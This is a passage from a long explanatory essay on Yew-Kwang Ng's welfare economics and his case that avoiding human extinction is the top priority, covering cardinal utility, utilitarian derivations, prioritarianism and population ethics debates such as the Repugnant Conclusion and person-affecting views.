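# Yew-Kwang Ng's welfare economics and the value of avoiding human extinction

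## Ng's claim and the economics it departs from

Yew-Kwang Ng is a welfare economist, who studies whether one state of society leaves people better off than another. On 22 February 2018, Ng gave the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford and argued that the world's "top priority should be the avoidance of possible global extinction". *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng 2018), the written version of the lecture, gives two reasons. The first is that extinction would eliminate many centuries of expected welfare, by which Ng means net happiness, the excess of good feelings over bad ones. The second is that if humanity survives the next century or two, science will probably raise welfare far above its present level, through techniques such as brain stimulation and genetic engineering. The loss would then be much larger than a projection of present-day life suggests.

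Ng paired this priority with reducing animal suffering. With enough political will, people could almost certainly spare animals a great deal of suffering with little sacrifice. The case for reducing extinction risk is instead that the loss would be so immense that even a small change in its probability matters greatly. Ng did not predict that extinction was near. Among man-made threats, the lecture concentrates on climate change, where Ng calls imminent extinction "very unlikely" but does not treat the chance as zero. Ng also mentions nuclear war and artificial superintelligence, but thought in 2018 that the world could leave superintelligence largely for the future.

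Ng was a professor at Monash University in Australia from 1985 to 2012, then held chairs at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Fudan University in Shanghai, and is an honorary professor at Peking University. Ng's first book on welfare economics, *Welfare Economics*, came out in 1979. The enlarged version, *Welfare Economics* (2004), extends the field from the study of preferences to that of happiness. *Happiness* (2022) briefly sets out Ng's views on what happiness is and how to measure it. From 2018 to 2023 Ng sat on the advisory board of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Van der Deijl (2023), in a review of *Happiness*, calls Ng a utilitarian "before it was cool", one of a small group who defended the view for decades when most economists and philosophers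 did not.

### How economists stopped measuring happiness

Nineteenth-century economists who wrote of "utility" generally meant satisfaction, which a person can have more or less of. Many English economists still used the word this way around 1930 when they argued for redistribution. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) set out their argument to locate a step he thought was false. In his account, they reasoned that the more one has of anything, the less one values another unit of it, so the more income one has, the less one values additional income. They concluded that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and that moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer.

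Robbins accepted the starting point as a claim about how one person ranks the uses of a good, but he rejected extending it to comparisons between people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. Neither method helps if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and a blood test would not measure it. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that his readers might find this claim hateful but could not refute it.

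Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day, and that a government may find it convenient to assume that its citizens have equal capacities for satisfaction, but he denied that this assumption was scientific. He added that even a proof that some policy raised total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

The doubt was older than Robbins: the economist W. S. Jevons wrote in 1871 that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind" (quoted in Levy and Peart 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). Two years after Robbins's essay, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, building on the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, stopped measuring even a single person's utility. In a passage that Levy and Peart reproduce, Hicks and Allen argue that an economist can construct a person's scale of preferences from observed conduct, but cannot determine a unique set of utility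 numbers behind it.

Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, explains that economists gave up measured utility because one central task of economics did not need it. To derive how much bread a household will buy at each price, an economist needs only the household's ranking of different baskets of goods. Any set of utility numbers that preserves the ranking yields the same demand curve, so under Occam's razor, the rule against needless assumptions, the economist should do without measured utility. Ng accepts all of this, and even calls the change an important advance in method. But Ng objects that economists went on to banish measured utility from questions that cannot be answered without it, and likens the ban to an order to shave off a moustache because it is no use for eating. Ng's list of those questions in 1997 already included choices that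 affect the probability of survival.

The ban has lasted, though it was never total. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, ranks Robbins's essay as one of the two most important works on economic method of the twentieth century. Samuelson and Nordhaus write in a 2010 edition of their introductory textbook, which Ng quotes, that economists today reject "the notion of a cardinal, measurable utility". But the Nobel laureate James Mirrlees built a theory of income tax on utilities that one can compare and add up, and a growing number of economists have studied happiness directly since Richard Easterlin's pioneering paper of 1974.

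Those who kept to the ban could still use the Pareto principle, which requires no comparison between people. It counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. But as Ng (2024) points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most changes help some people and hurt others, and the principle can't determine whether those changes are improvements. Spending to prevent extinction is such a change whenever people alive now bear a net cost for the sake of people who come later.

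### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Ordinal utility only ranks outcomes from better to worse, while cardinal utility also measures how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

Van der Deijl retells Ng's favourite illustration of the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility. It compares sitting at a desk writing, doing the same while an ant bites you, and suffering eternal agony. Everyone ranks these in the same order, from best to worst. If utility is purely ordinal, that ranking is all there is, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. On the cardinal view, the first gap is tiny and the second is enormous. In *Happiness*, the worst option is a pool of boiling water, and Ng says the second gap is at least many thousands of times as large as the first.

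Cardinal measures come in a weaker and a stronger form. On the Celsius scale, which is of the weaker form, a rise from 20 to 30 degrees equals a rise from 30 to 40, but 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20 because the zero is arbitrary. Weight is of the stronger form. It has a true zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another. Many economists who distrust talk of measured happiness accept utility numbers of the Celsius kind, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive from a person's choices among gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain ant bite and a one-in-a-million chance of the boiling water, with nothing happening otherwise. Then the gap in utility between the bite and the boiling water must be about a million times the gap between the bite and no bite.

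Ng makes the stronger claim that welfare has a zero point, at which a person is neither enjoying nor suffering, and that everyone can recognise this point in their own experience. The zero point is especially important in discussing extinction. An extinct species feels nothing, so in Ng's terms, whether its absence is a loss depends on whether the lives that would have followed would have had welfare above or below zero.

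### Why a ranking cannot put a price on survival

Suppose the risk of extinction over some period is 1 per cent, and a programme of environmental protection would lower it to 0.9 per cent but reduce consumption a little. Nobody disputes that survival with full consumption is better than survival with slightly less, and that both are better than extinction. The table gives two sets of welfare numbers consistent with this ranking.

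| | Survival, full consumption | Survival, reduced consumption | Extinction | Expected welfare without the programme | Expected welfare with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption matters little | 100 | 99.99 | 0 | 99.00 | 99.09 |
| Consumption matters more | 100 | 99 | 0 | 99.00 | 98.11 |

Expected welfare here is the sum of each outcome's welfare multiplied by its probability. The programme is worth having with the numbers in the upper row but not with those in the lower row. The outcomes are in the same order in both rows, so their order alone cannot determine whether the programme is worth having.

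What does decide it is a ratio. Write *V* for the whole value of surviving with full consumption, *c* for the welfare that people give up by consuming less, *p* for the risk without the programme and *q* for the risk with it. The programme raises expected welfare when

(1 − *q*)(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)*V* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

With the figures above, the sacrifice is worth making as long as it is less than about 0.1 per cent of the value of survival. *V* is a total utility, and *c*, for a small sacrifice, reflects marginal utility, the value of a little more spending. Ng argues that economists who confine themselves to ordinal utility cannot analyse extinction risk because they cannot compare the two.

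Strictly speaking, that is right, but it is less damaging to economists who allow von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These are enough for a single person, because anyone willing to rank gambles that include extinction reveals how *V* compares with *c*. Choosing for a society is harder because each person's utilities have their own unit, and most of the people whose lives are at stake do not exist yet, so no one can offer them a gamble. Adding up *V* across all of them requires a common unit and a common zero, which Robbins said science could not supply.

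Ng suggests estimating the ratio from what people pay to reduce their risk of death, from what they say when asked, and from assumed formulas that link happiness to consumption. Each method is inaccurate, so Ng would combine them. Ng also thinks happiness research favours the upper row of the table, because most people report being fairly happy and extra consumption adds little to their happiness once they are comfortable.

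### The argument in five premises

Put in plain words, the moral part of Ng's case has five premises.

1. Only happiness matters ultimately. Knowledge, freedom or friendship is good for the happiness that it brings, now or later, to oneself or to others.
2. Happiness comes in amounts that one can compare between people, and there is a point at which the amount is zero.
3. The social aim is the sum of these amounts, with everyone's happiness weighing the same.
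4. People who may never be born count. The happiness that they would have belongs in the sum.
5. Under uncertainty, the right choice is the one with the highest expected welfare.

Philosophers have names for parts of this list. Ng defines welfarism as the view that only the welfare of individuals, human or not, ultimately matters. Because Ng also defines welfare as net happiness, this amounts to the claim that only happiness ultimately matters. Other welfarists think of welfare differently, for instance as getting what one wants. Utilitarianism is welfarism plus the rule that everyone's welfare is added up with equal weight. Prioritarians are welfarists but not utilitarians, because they give more weight to gains for the worse off. Neither welfarism nor utilitarianism specifies whose welfare to include. A utilitarian could consistently add up the welfare of those who will exist in any case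 and leave out people whose existence depends on the choice.

Ng thinks that on most practical questions about doing good, people who reject welfarism, such as Kantians, need not differ much from those who accept it. Extinction is more likely to divide them than most questions. Nearly everyone agrees that the end of humanity would be terrible, but Ng makes the stronger claim that preventing it ranks above every other problem, because of the size of the total welfare at stake.

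Ng's conclusion also depends on facts. Future people must be numerous, and their welfare must be positive on balance. Action today must be able to lower the risk at an acceptable cost, which is why Ng focuses on man-made dangers and largely leaves asteroids to later generations. The distant future must also keep significant weight in the calculation, so Ng discounts future welfare only for the chance that it never comes about. If future lives held more suffering than enjoyment, the same five premises would imply that extinction is a gain.

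## Why Ng holds that only happiness matters and that it can be added up

### From feeling to value

Ng can treat the loss from extinction as a single quantity only if happiness is all that ultimately matters. In *Happiness*, Ng concedes that an argument for a value judgement can be persuasive but cannot prove it. The core of Ng's argument is as follows.

1. In a world that never contains a being able to enjoy or suffer, nothing matters. Such a world may grow warmer or colder, but no change makes anyone better or worse off.
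2. Other things being equal, it is bad to inflict pain and good to have happiness.
3. So if something matters, it must ultimately be because of its effects on happiness or pain.

Ng concludes that only happiness matters by comparing a world without feeling, where nothing matters, with a world like ours, where some things do. He reasons that feeling is the only relevant difference between them, so it must be the source of whatever matters. On this view, knowledge and justice matter only as means to happiness, just as sales matter to a firm that cares only about profit.

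In a review, Van der Deijl agrees that feeling makes a great difference, but denies that the conclusion follows. There is no film without pictures, yet the actors' voices and the soundtrack also help to make a film good. Feeling could likewise be a precondition of value. Once beings can feel, their friendships, their knowledge and the satisfaction of their desires might be good for them beyond the pleasure involved. Even if only experiences can benefit us, it is unclear why only their pleasantness should count. The experience of a mutually caring friendship seems to offer more than a nice feeling.

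An earlier version of the argument comes closer to meeting this objection. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, considers beings who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain. They could know things and tell lies, so if nothing matters in their world, knowledge and honesty have no value by themselves. Ng imagines that everyone in our world loses all feeling and all memory of having had it, and that a man called Arthur insists that lying would still be wrong. He then imagines another world, where lies do no harm and people tell them as we tell jokes. If everyone there also loses feeling and memory, and the two worlds become identical, Arthur's counterpart insists that lying would still be good. The same act in the same world can't be both, so Ng concludes that it has no moral significance. But this shows only that the two men can't both be right, and someone who thinks lying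 is wrong in itself will say that the counterpart is mistaken. Van der Deijl's point also still holds, because knowledge might be worth something only to beings who feel and yet be worth more than the feeling it gives them.

Ng also argues that anyone with several basic values needs something else to decide between them when they conflict. A Melbourne radio station once sacked a broadcaster for racist comments, which set free speech against non-racism, and Ng would settle such cases by the ultimate damage to welfare. A single standard is convenient, but the need to decide between values does not show that people have only one basic value. To test the value of knowledge, Ng imagines two peoples, one rich and one poor, who live light years apart and can't help each other. Learning of each other would make both miserable, so Ng calls the knowledge bad. People who value knowledge for its own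 sake can agree, and say that the misery outweighs its value. Ng answers that the knowledge would be undesirable even if it lowered welfare only slightly, but they dispute that.

If Ng is wrong that only happiness matters, extinction may be an even greater loss, since it would also end knowledge, art and friendship. But adding up happiness would then not be enough to measure the loss.

### The experience machine, Kant and rights

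The best-known challenge to the view that only happiness matters is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give people wonderful experiences of things they were not actually doing. Most people say they would refuse to connect, even for far more pleasure than they have now, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

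Ng accepts that most people would refuse, but thinks evolution explains why. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes. It made eating pleasant and injury painful, so what helps survival and reproduction usually, but not always, feels good. Ng's example is a man who sleeps with a stranger even though he has calculated that the risk of AIDS makes the expected effect on his welfare negative. Ng explains the drive to accomplish things in the same way. It helped our ancestors, and upbringing strengthens it, so we recoil from the machine even when it would be better for us. Ng would refuse too, but only so as to keep helping others through work. If that were impossible, and connecting made nobody else miserable, Ng would "gladly choose to hook up".

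This explains why people might refuse the machine even if only happiness mattered, but it does not show that they would be wrong to refuse. Evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure, so an evolutionary origin cannot discredit a preference by itself. Ng would say that we know the value of happiness directly, by enjoying it, but someone who values contact with reality may find its value just as evident. Ng's charge of irrationality is also circular. Ng defines an irrational preference as one that goes against a person's own welfare for reasons other than ignorance or concern for others. Refusing the machine then counts as irrational for a well-informed person with nobody to help, but only because the definition already makes happiness the standard.

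Immanuel Kant held that some duties bind us whatever the consequences. Ng does not object to Kant's demands that we act only on principles we could will everyone to follow and that we never treat a person merely as a means. We use a pencil merely as a means because it has no feelings to consider, but adding up everyone's welfare takes each person's feelings into account. Ng does reject treating moral rules as absolute, as Kant did when he insisted that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is hiding. Ng compares this with the rule in China, upheld for centuries until the early 1900s, that a widow must never remarry. People treated that rule as sacred, and it caused enormous misery.

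Ng sees rights as rules that we should keep because keeping them generally makes people happier. He thinks it may even be wise to treat them as sacred in politics. But if the Devil offered everyone ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile, a right to free contract would let each person accept, and if everybody did, humanity would die out in about a hundred years. Ng assumes that future lives would be happy on average, so the loss would far exceed the gain to the living. He concludes that the right should be overridden, unless overriding it would be even more disastrous. Ng adds that nobody can consistently claim that a right is independent of welfare and also make an exception for disasters, because the exception makes the right depend on welfare.

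A defender of rights can resist that last step, because a right can have weight that does not come from welfare and still give way when enough welfare is at stake. The Devil's offer therefore counts only against absolute rights. Ng's reading of Kant also leaves out the concern that matters most to many Kantians, which is that we should not use a person merely as a means. If we sacrificed one person to raise total welfare, a Kantian would say we had done this even though we had counted that person's welfare in the total.

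### Amounts of happiness and the zero point

Even if only happiness matters, it can't be added up unless it comes in amounts. Ng argues that it does, using everyday examples, such as the ant bite and the boiling water, and an evolutionary argument. In the evolutionary argument, an animal must choose between actions *a* and *b* without knowing which of two equally likely states of the world, *x* or *y*, is real. Fitness here means success in surviving and reproducing.

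| | State *x* | State *y* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness from *a* | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Fitness from *b* | 5 | 22 | 13.5 |
| Welfare from *a* | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Welfare from *b* | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |

Natural selection favours *a*, which has the higher average fitness. The welfare figures rank the four outcomes in the same order as the fitness figures, but an animal that maximises its expected welfare will choose *b* and tend to leave fewer descendants. So to guide an animal well, feelings must rank outcomes correctly, and the gaps between them must also be about the right size.

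The example assumes that feelings track fitness closely, while Ng's reply to Nozick depends on feelings sometimes failing to track it. But a rough match is enough to make the sizes of the gaps meaningful. The example doesn't show how one being's feelings compare with another's. If all of an animal's feelings were ten times as strong, its expected welfare from *a* and *b*, when feelings match fitness, would be 150 and 135 instead of 15 and 13.5, and it would still choose *a*. Two people could likewise make the same choices while one felt everything ten times as strongly.

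Adding 100 to every welfare figure would not change the choice either, so Ng needs a separate argument for a zero point. Producing pleasure or pain takes energy, so Ng infers that activities that neither help nor harm fitness should produce neither feeling, and that this neutral state is zero. Ng also points out that people can sensibly say they would rather not have been born than lead a miserable life, which implies a line between lives worth having and lives that are not.

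The zero point also allows one comparison between people. Two people whose pleasures exactly cancel their pains both have zero net happiness, even if one has much larger pleasures and pains than the other. Ng therefore recommends telling survey respondents that 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 means neutral. Otherwise they may choose different scores for neutral, perhaps because the pass mark in exams is 50 out of 100 in many Western countries but 60 in China.

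How we judge extinction depends on where the neutral point of happiness lies. Suppose two people's lives score 3 and 5 on a scale whose neutral point we do not know. We can tell who is happier, but not whether either life is better than none. If the neutral point is 2, both lives are better than none, and if it is 6, neither is. Ng's energy argument gives a reason to think that a neutral point exists, but we cannot use it to work out where people place that point when they answer a survey.

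### A common unit

Adding up different people's happiness also requires a common unit. Some comparisons seem safe without one. Ng is at least 99.99 per cent confident that a stranger's preference for an ant bite over boiling water is far stronger than your preference for avoiding an ant bite, because boiling water threatens survival and an ant bite hardly does. But most policies involve much closer comparisons.

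Ng draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is the same amount for everyone. You may prefer two spoons of sugar in your coffee to one and a half, but Ng notes that you cannot taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. You may be unable to tell 2 from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, and still prefer 2 to 1.9. In principle, one could measure happiness by counting these smallest noticeable steps from the neutral point.

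Ng developed a survey method from this idea in 1996 and tested it. The method is harder to use than an ordinary questionnaire, so Ng suggests using it on small representative samples and working out how the results correspond to larger samples' answers to ordinary questionnaires.

Ordinary answers may need such a correction because they are probably not proportional to happiness. Someone who reports 90 out of 100 and then becomes twice as happy can't report 180, and might report 95. Ng thinks people therefore use the scale somewhat like the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each extra point stands for a tenfold increase. Standards also shift over time. Ng rates life four decades ago 6 and the present 9, which is a fourfold rise in net happiness if 5 is neutral, but would probably have answered 8 at the time. It is therefore doubtful that such scores can validly be averaged or multiplied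 by years of life. Ng would still use them this way until there is something better, since reported happiness correlates with reports from friends and family and with measures of brain activity. Those correlations are evidence that the answers track happiness, but not that each step on the scale is the same size.

### Deriving the equal-weight sum

Edgeworth called the equality of these smallest increments "a first principle incapable of proof". In *Bentham or Bergson?*, Ng (1975) derived both this equality and the rule that social welfare is the equally weighted sum of individual welfare from other premises. Ng and the philosopher Peter Singer restated the argument in 1981. The argument's premises are as follows.

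- **Limited sensitivity.** People do not notice sufficiently small changes in their welfare.
- **Weak majority preference.** If nobody prefers *y* to *x*, and at least half the people prefer *x* to *y*, then social welfare is higher in *x*. With an odd number of people, one fewer than half of the next even number must prefer *x*, and at least one other person must be no worse off in it.
- **Continuity.** Social welfare does not jump when individual welfare changes by a tiny amount.
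- **A consistent ranking.** Society can rank any two situations, and if *x* is as good as *y* and *y* is as good as *z*, then *x* is as good as *z*.

Take four people, and call the largest change that a person fails to notice one unit.

| Change | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From *x* to *y* | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From *y* to *z* | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| From *x* to *z* | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

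Nobody notices the change from *x* to *y*. If Ann and Ben gained slightly more, they would notice, and the majority principle would make *y* better than *x*. If Cara and Dev lost slightly more, the principle would make *y* worse. Social welfare changes continuously, so at the boundary *x* and *y* must be equally good. The same reasoning makes *y* and *z* equally good, and so *x* and *z*. The only difference between *x* and *z* is that Ann has two more units and Dev has two fewer. Ng points out that the choice of these two people and of the starting point is arbitrary. Society must then be indifferent to who has the units, and only the total matters.

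The derivation shows how society must weigh the smallest noticeable increments if it accepts the premises, but not that those increments feel equally strong. Suppose Ann's smallest noticeable change is ten times as intense as Dev's. The majority principle still ranks a gain that Dev just notices above a loss that Ann just fails to notice, although her loss is nearly ten times as great in feeling. Ng finds it unacceptable to count a change that someone notices for less than one that nobody notices. But a person who can distinguish finer differences in mood has more units between misery and joy than someone who can't, and so has more influence on the total, even if both feel misery and joy equally strongly.

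In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend the use of just noticeable differences. They argue that human perception has limited, measurable accuracy, so these differences determine a person's utility numbers almost uniquely. This answers the complaint that data on choices can never support a comparison between people. Treating one person's noticeable difference as worth the same as another's still requires a further moral or psychological premise.

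The majority principle is also more demanding than it first appears. Each application imposes only losses too small to notice, but repeated applications can take Dev from comfort to misery. This is a reason to re-examine the principle, although it does not make the derivation invalid.

Gordon (1983), in *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism*, calls the argument ingenious and says that the majority principle sounds acceptable, but rejects the derivation. Ng and Singer (1983), in *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism: A Reply*, answer that Gordon confuses a social ranking in general with a utilitarian one. They defend the assumption of a consistent ranking by arguing that everyone's welfare is already known in the situations to be ranked. The derivation depends on this assumption. A person can be indifferent between each cup of coffee in a series and the next, yet not between the first and the last.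 If society's indifference were like that, the step from *x* to *z* would fail. Ng and Singer (1990), in *An argument for utilitarianism*, reply that social indifference in the derivation is exact and does not come from a failure to notice a difference.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Equal weights mean that an extra unit of happiness counts the same whether it goes to someone miserable or someone joyful. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that inequalities in a just society must benefit its least advantaged members. Ng takes this as a rule to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, and tests it on a mother with five children. If she moves to a mountain resort for the sake of the sickest child, the children have welfare levels of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9. If she stays at home, they have 9,000, 9,000, 9,000, 9,000 and 8. The rule favours the resort, but Ng says no sane mother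 would choose it.

Ng adds that a child who did not yet know which of the five it would be should want the mother to maximise the total. Staying at home gives an average of 7,201.6, against 9.8 at the resort. It makes sense to avoid risks with income, because each extra unit of income adds less happiness than the last. But Ng thinks it irrational to avoid risks with happiness itself, provided that the figures already include any anxiety.

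Van der Deijl objects that Rawls meant his principle for the institutions of a just society, alongside other principles, and agreed that it would be implausible in cases like the mother's. Ng also offers a false choice between maximising the sum of welfare and looking only at the worst off. Many people who reject the second option become prioritarians, who can agree with utilitarians about Ng's example. Suppose a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so that each further unit counts for less. Staying at home then scores about 382 and the resort about 16. Prioritarians and utilitarians disagree over other cases, such as whether two people should have welfare levels of 100 and 4 or 49 each. The unequal option has the higher total welfare, 104 to 98, but the equal one has the higher total of square roots, 14 to 12.

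In a footnote on equality, Ng gives two replies that bear on prioritarianism. One is that happiness, unlike income, cannot bring diminishing amounts of happiness. That is true, but prioritarians do not deny it, because the extra weight they give to the worse off is a moral one.

Ng's other, stronger reply is that any rule that departs from the simple sum will sometimes count a noticeable gain for less than an unnoticeable loss. If welfare is measured in just noticeable steps, then under the square-root rule, raising someone from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05 to the total, while lowering someone from 4 to 3.7 subtracts about 0.08. The prioritarian must therefore reject a change that one person would notice and welcome in order to spare another a loss they would never notice. That is an uncomfortable result, but a committed prioritarian can accept it. Unnoticed losses are still losses, as Ng's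 own sum assumes, and on the prioritarian view they matter more when they fall on someone badly off. The majority principle rules this out from the start, since it applies no matter how well off the winners and losers are, so it gives prioritarians little independent reason to abandon their view.

The disagreement affects how much people today should give up to prevent extinction. Ng expects later generations to be far happier than we are. If everyone's happiness is weighted equally, a unit of theirs counts as much as a unit for someone who is badly off now. A prioritarian would give it less weight, and so would need a larger gain to justify a sacrifice by today's poor.

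## Whether people who may never be born count

Ng's derivation of the equal-weight sum starts from the preferences of a fixed group. People who are never born have no preferences, so the derivation does not cover the happy lives that extinction would prevent. Since those lives make up most of the loss that concerns Ng, he needs a separate argument for counting them.

### Average or total

When the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest total welfare also has the highest average. When the number can change, it may not. On the total view, adding anyone whose life has positive welfare is an improvement, while on the average view it is an improvement only if the newcomer is happier than the average.

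In *Happiness*, Ng tests the average view on two societies. In one, ten people have 1,000 units of welfare each. In the other, the same ten have 1,100 units each, and a million more people have 990 each. Average welfare is 1,000 in the first society and about 990 in the second, so on the average view the first is better. Yet the original ten are happier in the second, and the extra million live almost as well as the ten do in the first. Ng calls this "bad moral philosophy". It conflicts with his Mere Addition Principle, which is that adding happy people without making any existing person worse off is a good change.

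The average view may still favour human survival. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, and future people are much happier than past ones, as Ng expects, their existence raises it. But their number matters little on this view once they far outnumber everyone who came before. Doubling it would then barely change the average, though it would double what they add to the total.

The total view has an awkward result of its own, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that for any population, however large and happy, a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

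### Why Theory X does not exist

Parfit hoped someone would find a theory, which he called Theory X, that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without implying something equally hard to accept. In *What should we do about future generations?*, Ng (1989) compared three populations to prove that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping both the Mere Addition Principle and a modest principle about equality.

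| Population | Original 1,000 people | Another 999,000 people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | do not exist | 100,000 |
| A+ | 100 each | 1 each | 1,099,000 |
| E | 1.1 each | 1.1 each | 1,100,000 |

1. Moving from A to A+ adds people whose lives are just worth living and changes nothing for the original 1,000. By the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is better than A, or at the very least no worse.
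2. Moving from A+ to E makes everyone equal and raises the total. Ng's principle of Non-antiegalitarianism applies to two outcomes that contain the same people. If everyone has the same welfare in one of them, and its total is higher, it is better. So E is better than A+.
3. If E is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then a consistent ranking must place E above A.

A million people with 1.1 units each are therefore better than 1,000 people with 100 each. The gap can be as wide as we like. Start with *N* people at a high level *H*, add *M* people at a tiny level *e*, and then give everyone 2*e*. The second step raises the total when

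(*N* + *M*) × 2*e* > *NH* + *Me*, which simplifies to *M* > *N*(*H* − 2*e*)/*e*.

Some number *M* satisfies this however high *H* is and however small *e* is. With 1,000 people at 100 and *e* at 0.01, ten million extra people are enough, and everyone ends up with 0.02. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, and it follows here without assuming that only the total matters.

Non-antiegalitarianism is less secure than *No theory X in shining armour* suggests. That post, on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces Ng's own, much larger figures and calls the principle seemingly "impregnable". In the step from A+ to E, each of the original 1,000 people loses 98.9 units so that each of the others can gain a tenth of a unit. Anyone who denies that a great many tiny gains can outweigh a heavy loss will reject this step. Ng can't reject it, because his equal-weight sum already permits such trades.

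Ng constructed a compromise, Theory X′, which gives less weight to additional lives as the population grows. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up the Mere Addition Principle in what Ng considers less compelling cases. But according to *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed in 2000 that some principles of this type can favour adding people with negative welfare over adding people with positive welfare.

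For impartial comparisons, Ng prefers the total view and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. To explain why we resist it, he imagines three worlds. The first contains one being with 100 billion units of welfare, the second a billion people with 200 units each, and the third a billion billion people with 0.001 units each. Total welfare rises from 100 billion units in the first to 200 billion in the second and a million billion in the third, yet most people like the second best. Ng thinks we favour it because it resembles our own world and because we fail to grasp such large numbers. That may be so, but someone who thinks that both the number of lives and their quality matter could rank the second world first without bias.

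Ng overstates the agreement when he writes in *Happiness* that 29 authors support his view that the Repugnant Conclusion is not really repugnant. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), the 29, including Ng, hold that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that research should stop treating its avoidance as the central goal. But they "do not here endorse or oppose" the conclusion itself. Some of them distrust the intuition against it for reasons like Ng's, while others hold the shared position for different reasons.

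### Making people happy and making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson proposed a different answer: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that many views of this kind start from the idea that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. If we never create a happy person, nobody is worse off for it.

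Few people are as neutral about creating miserable people as they are about creating happy ones. Most defenders of person-affecting views therefore hold that we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, but need not create people who would certainly have good ones. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, traces the appeal of this asymmetry to the idea of a complaint. Someone we create who has a bad life has a complaint against our choice, whereas someone who would have been happy, but whom we decline to create, never exists to have one.

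Treating the addition of happy people as neutral is not enough to block Ng's proof. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng points out that if adding them leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, then A+ is as good as A, and E is still better than both. Someone who holds a person-affecting view has to reject one of the proof's steps.

One option is to give up the consistent ranking. Suppose we judge each pair of outcomes only by the people who exist in both. Then A+ is as good as A, because the original 1,000 fare the same, and E is better than A+. But A is better than E, because the original 1,000 would fall from 100 to 1.1. No consistent ranking can include all three verdicts. Thomas accepts that, given the asymmetry, there is probably no consistent ranking of what we ought to choose, and suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also form a cycle.

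Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, instead rejects the Mere Addition Principle. On Roberts's view, adding happy people is neutral as long as no available alternative would be better for them. When E is available, the extra people in A+ have 1 unit each but could have had 1.1. This avoidable loss can make A+ worse than A. The drawback is that the comparison between A and A+ depends on whether a third outcome is available.

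Roberts and Ng disagree most directly about how to count people who are never born. Ng treats an unborn person like an existing person with zero welfare, so creating someone with 10 units is as good as raising an existing person from 0 to 10, provided nobody else is affected. Roberts imagines a two-year-old whose welfare falls from 10 to 0, and thinks that creating twenty more children would not make up for it. On Ng's view, one extra child with 10 units would be enough. Roberts does not deny that someone who would have been happy loses something by never existing, but holds that a loss counts morally against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

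### Replies to the person-affecting view

Ng replies with what he calls the Extinction Paradox. If the happiness of possible people counts for nothing, we should let humanity die out whenever that would make everyone alive slightly happier. Most people would find this unacceptable, though a committed defender of neutrality can say that the view implies exactly this.

Parfit's non-identity problem raises a more general difficulty. Who is born depends on when their parents conceive them, and large policies change who meets whom and when. Parfit (1982) argued in *Future generations* that a policy that uses up resources may be worse for none of the people who later live with its results, because they would not have existed without it and their lives are still worth living. Thornley gives a simple case in which we must create either Healthy, a person with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, a different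 person with a welfare of 1. "Narrow" person-affecting views permit either choice, because neither person exists in both outcomes. "Wide" views treat the two as counterparts and require us to create Healthy.

The non-identity problem is a strong objection to narrow views, but it does not establish Ng's conclusion. In Thornley's case, somebody is born whatever we choose, while extinction changes how many people are born. A wide view can require us to make future people's lives better without requiring that any such people exist.

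The philosopher John Broome argues against neutrality about numbers. Suppose Pia has 10 units of welfare whether she has no child, a child with 5 units or a child with 8. If adding a child leaves the outcome exactly as good, both outcomes with a child are as good as the one without, and so as good as each other. But the outcome with 8 is better, because the child is better off and Pia's welfare is the same.

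A defender of neutrality might reply that outcomes with and without the child can't be ranked precisely, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Now suppose giving the child 8 units takes one unit from Pia.

| | Pia | Child |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | does not exist |
| Modest life | 10 | 5 |
| Better life, at a cost | 9 | 8 |

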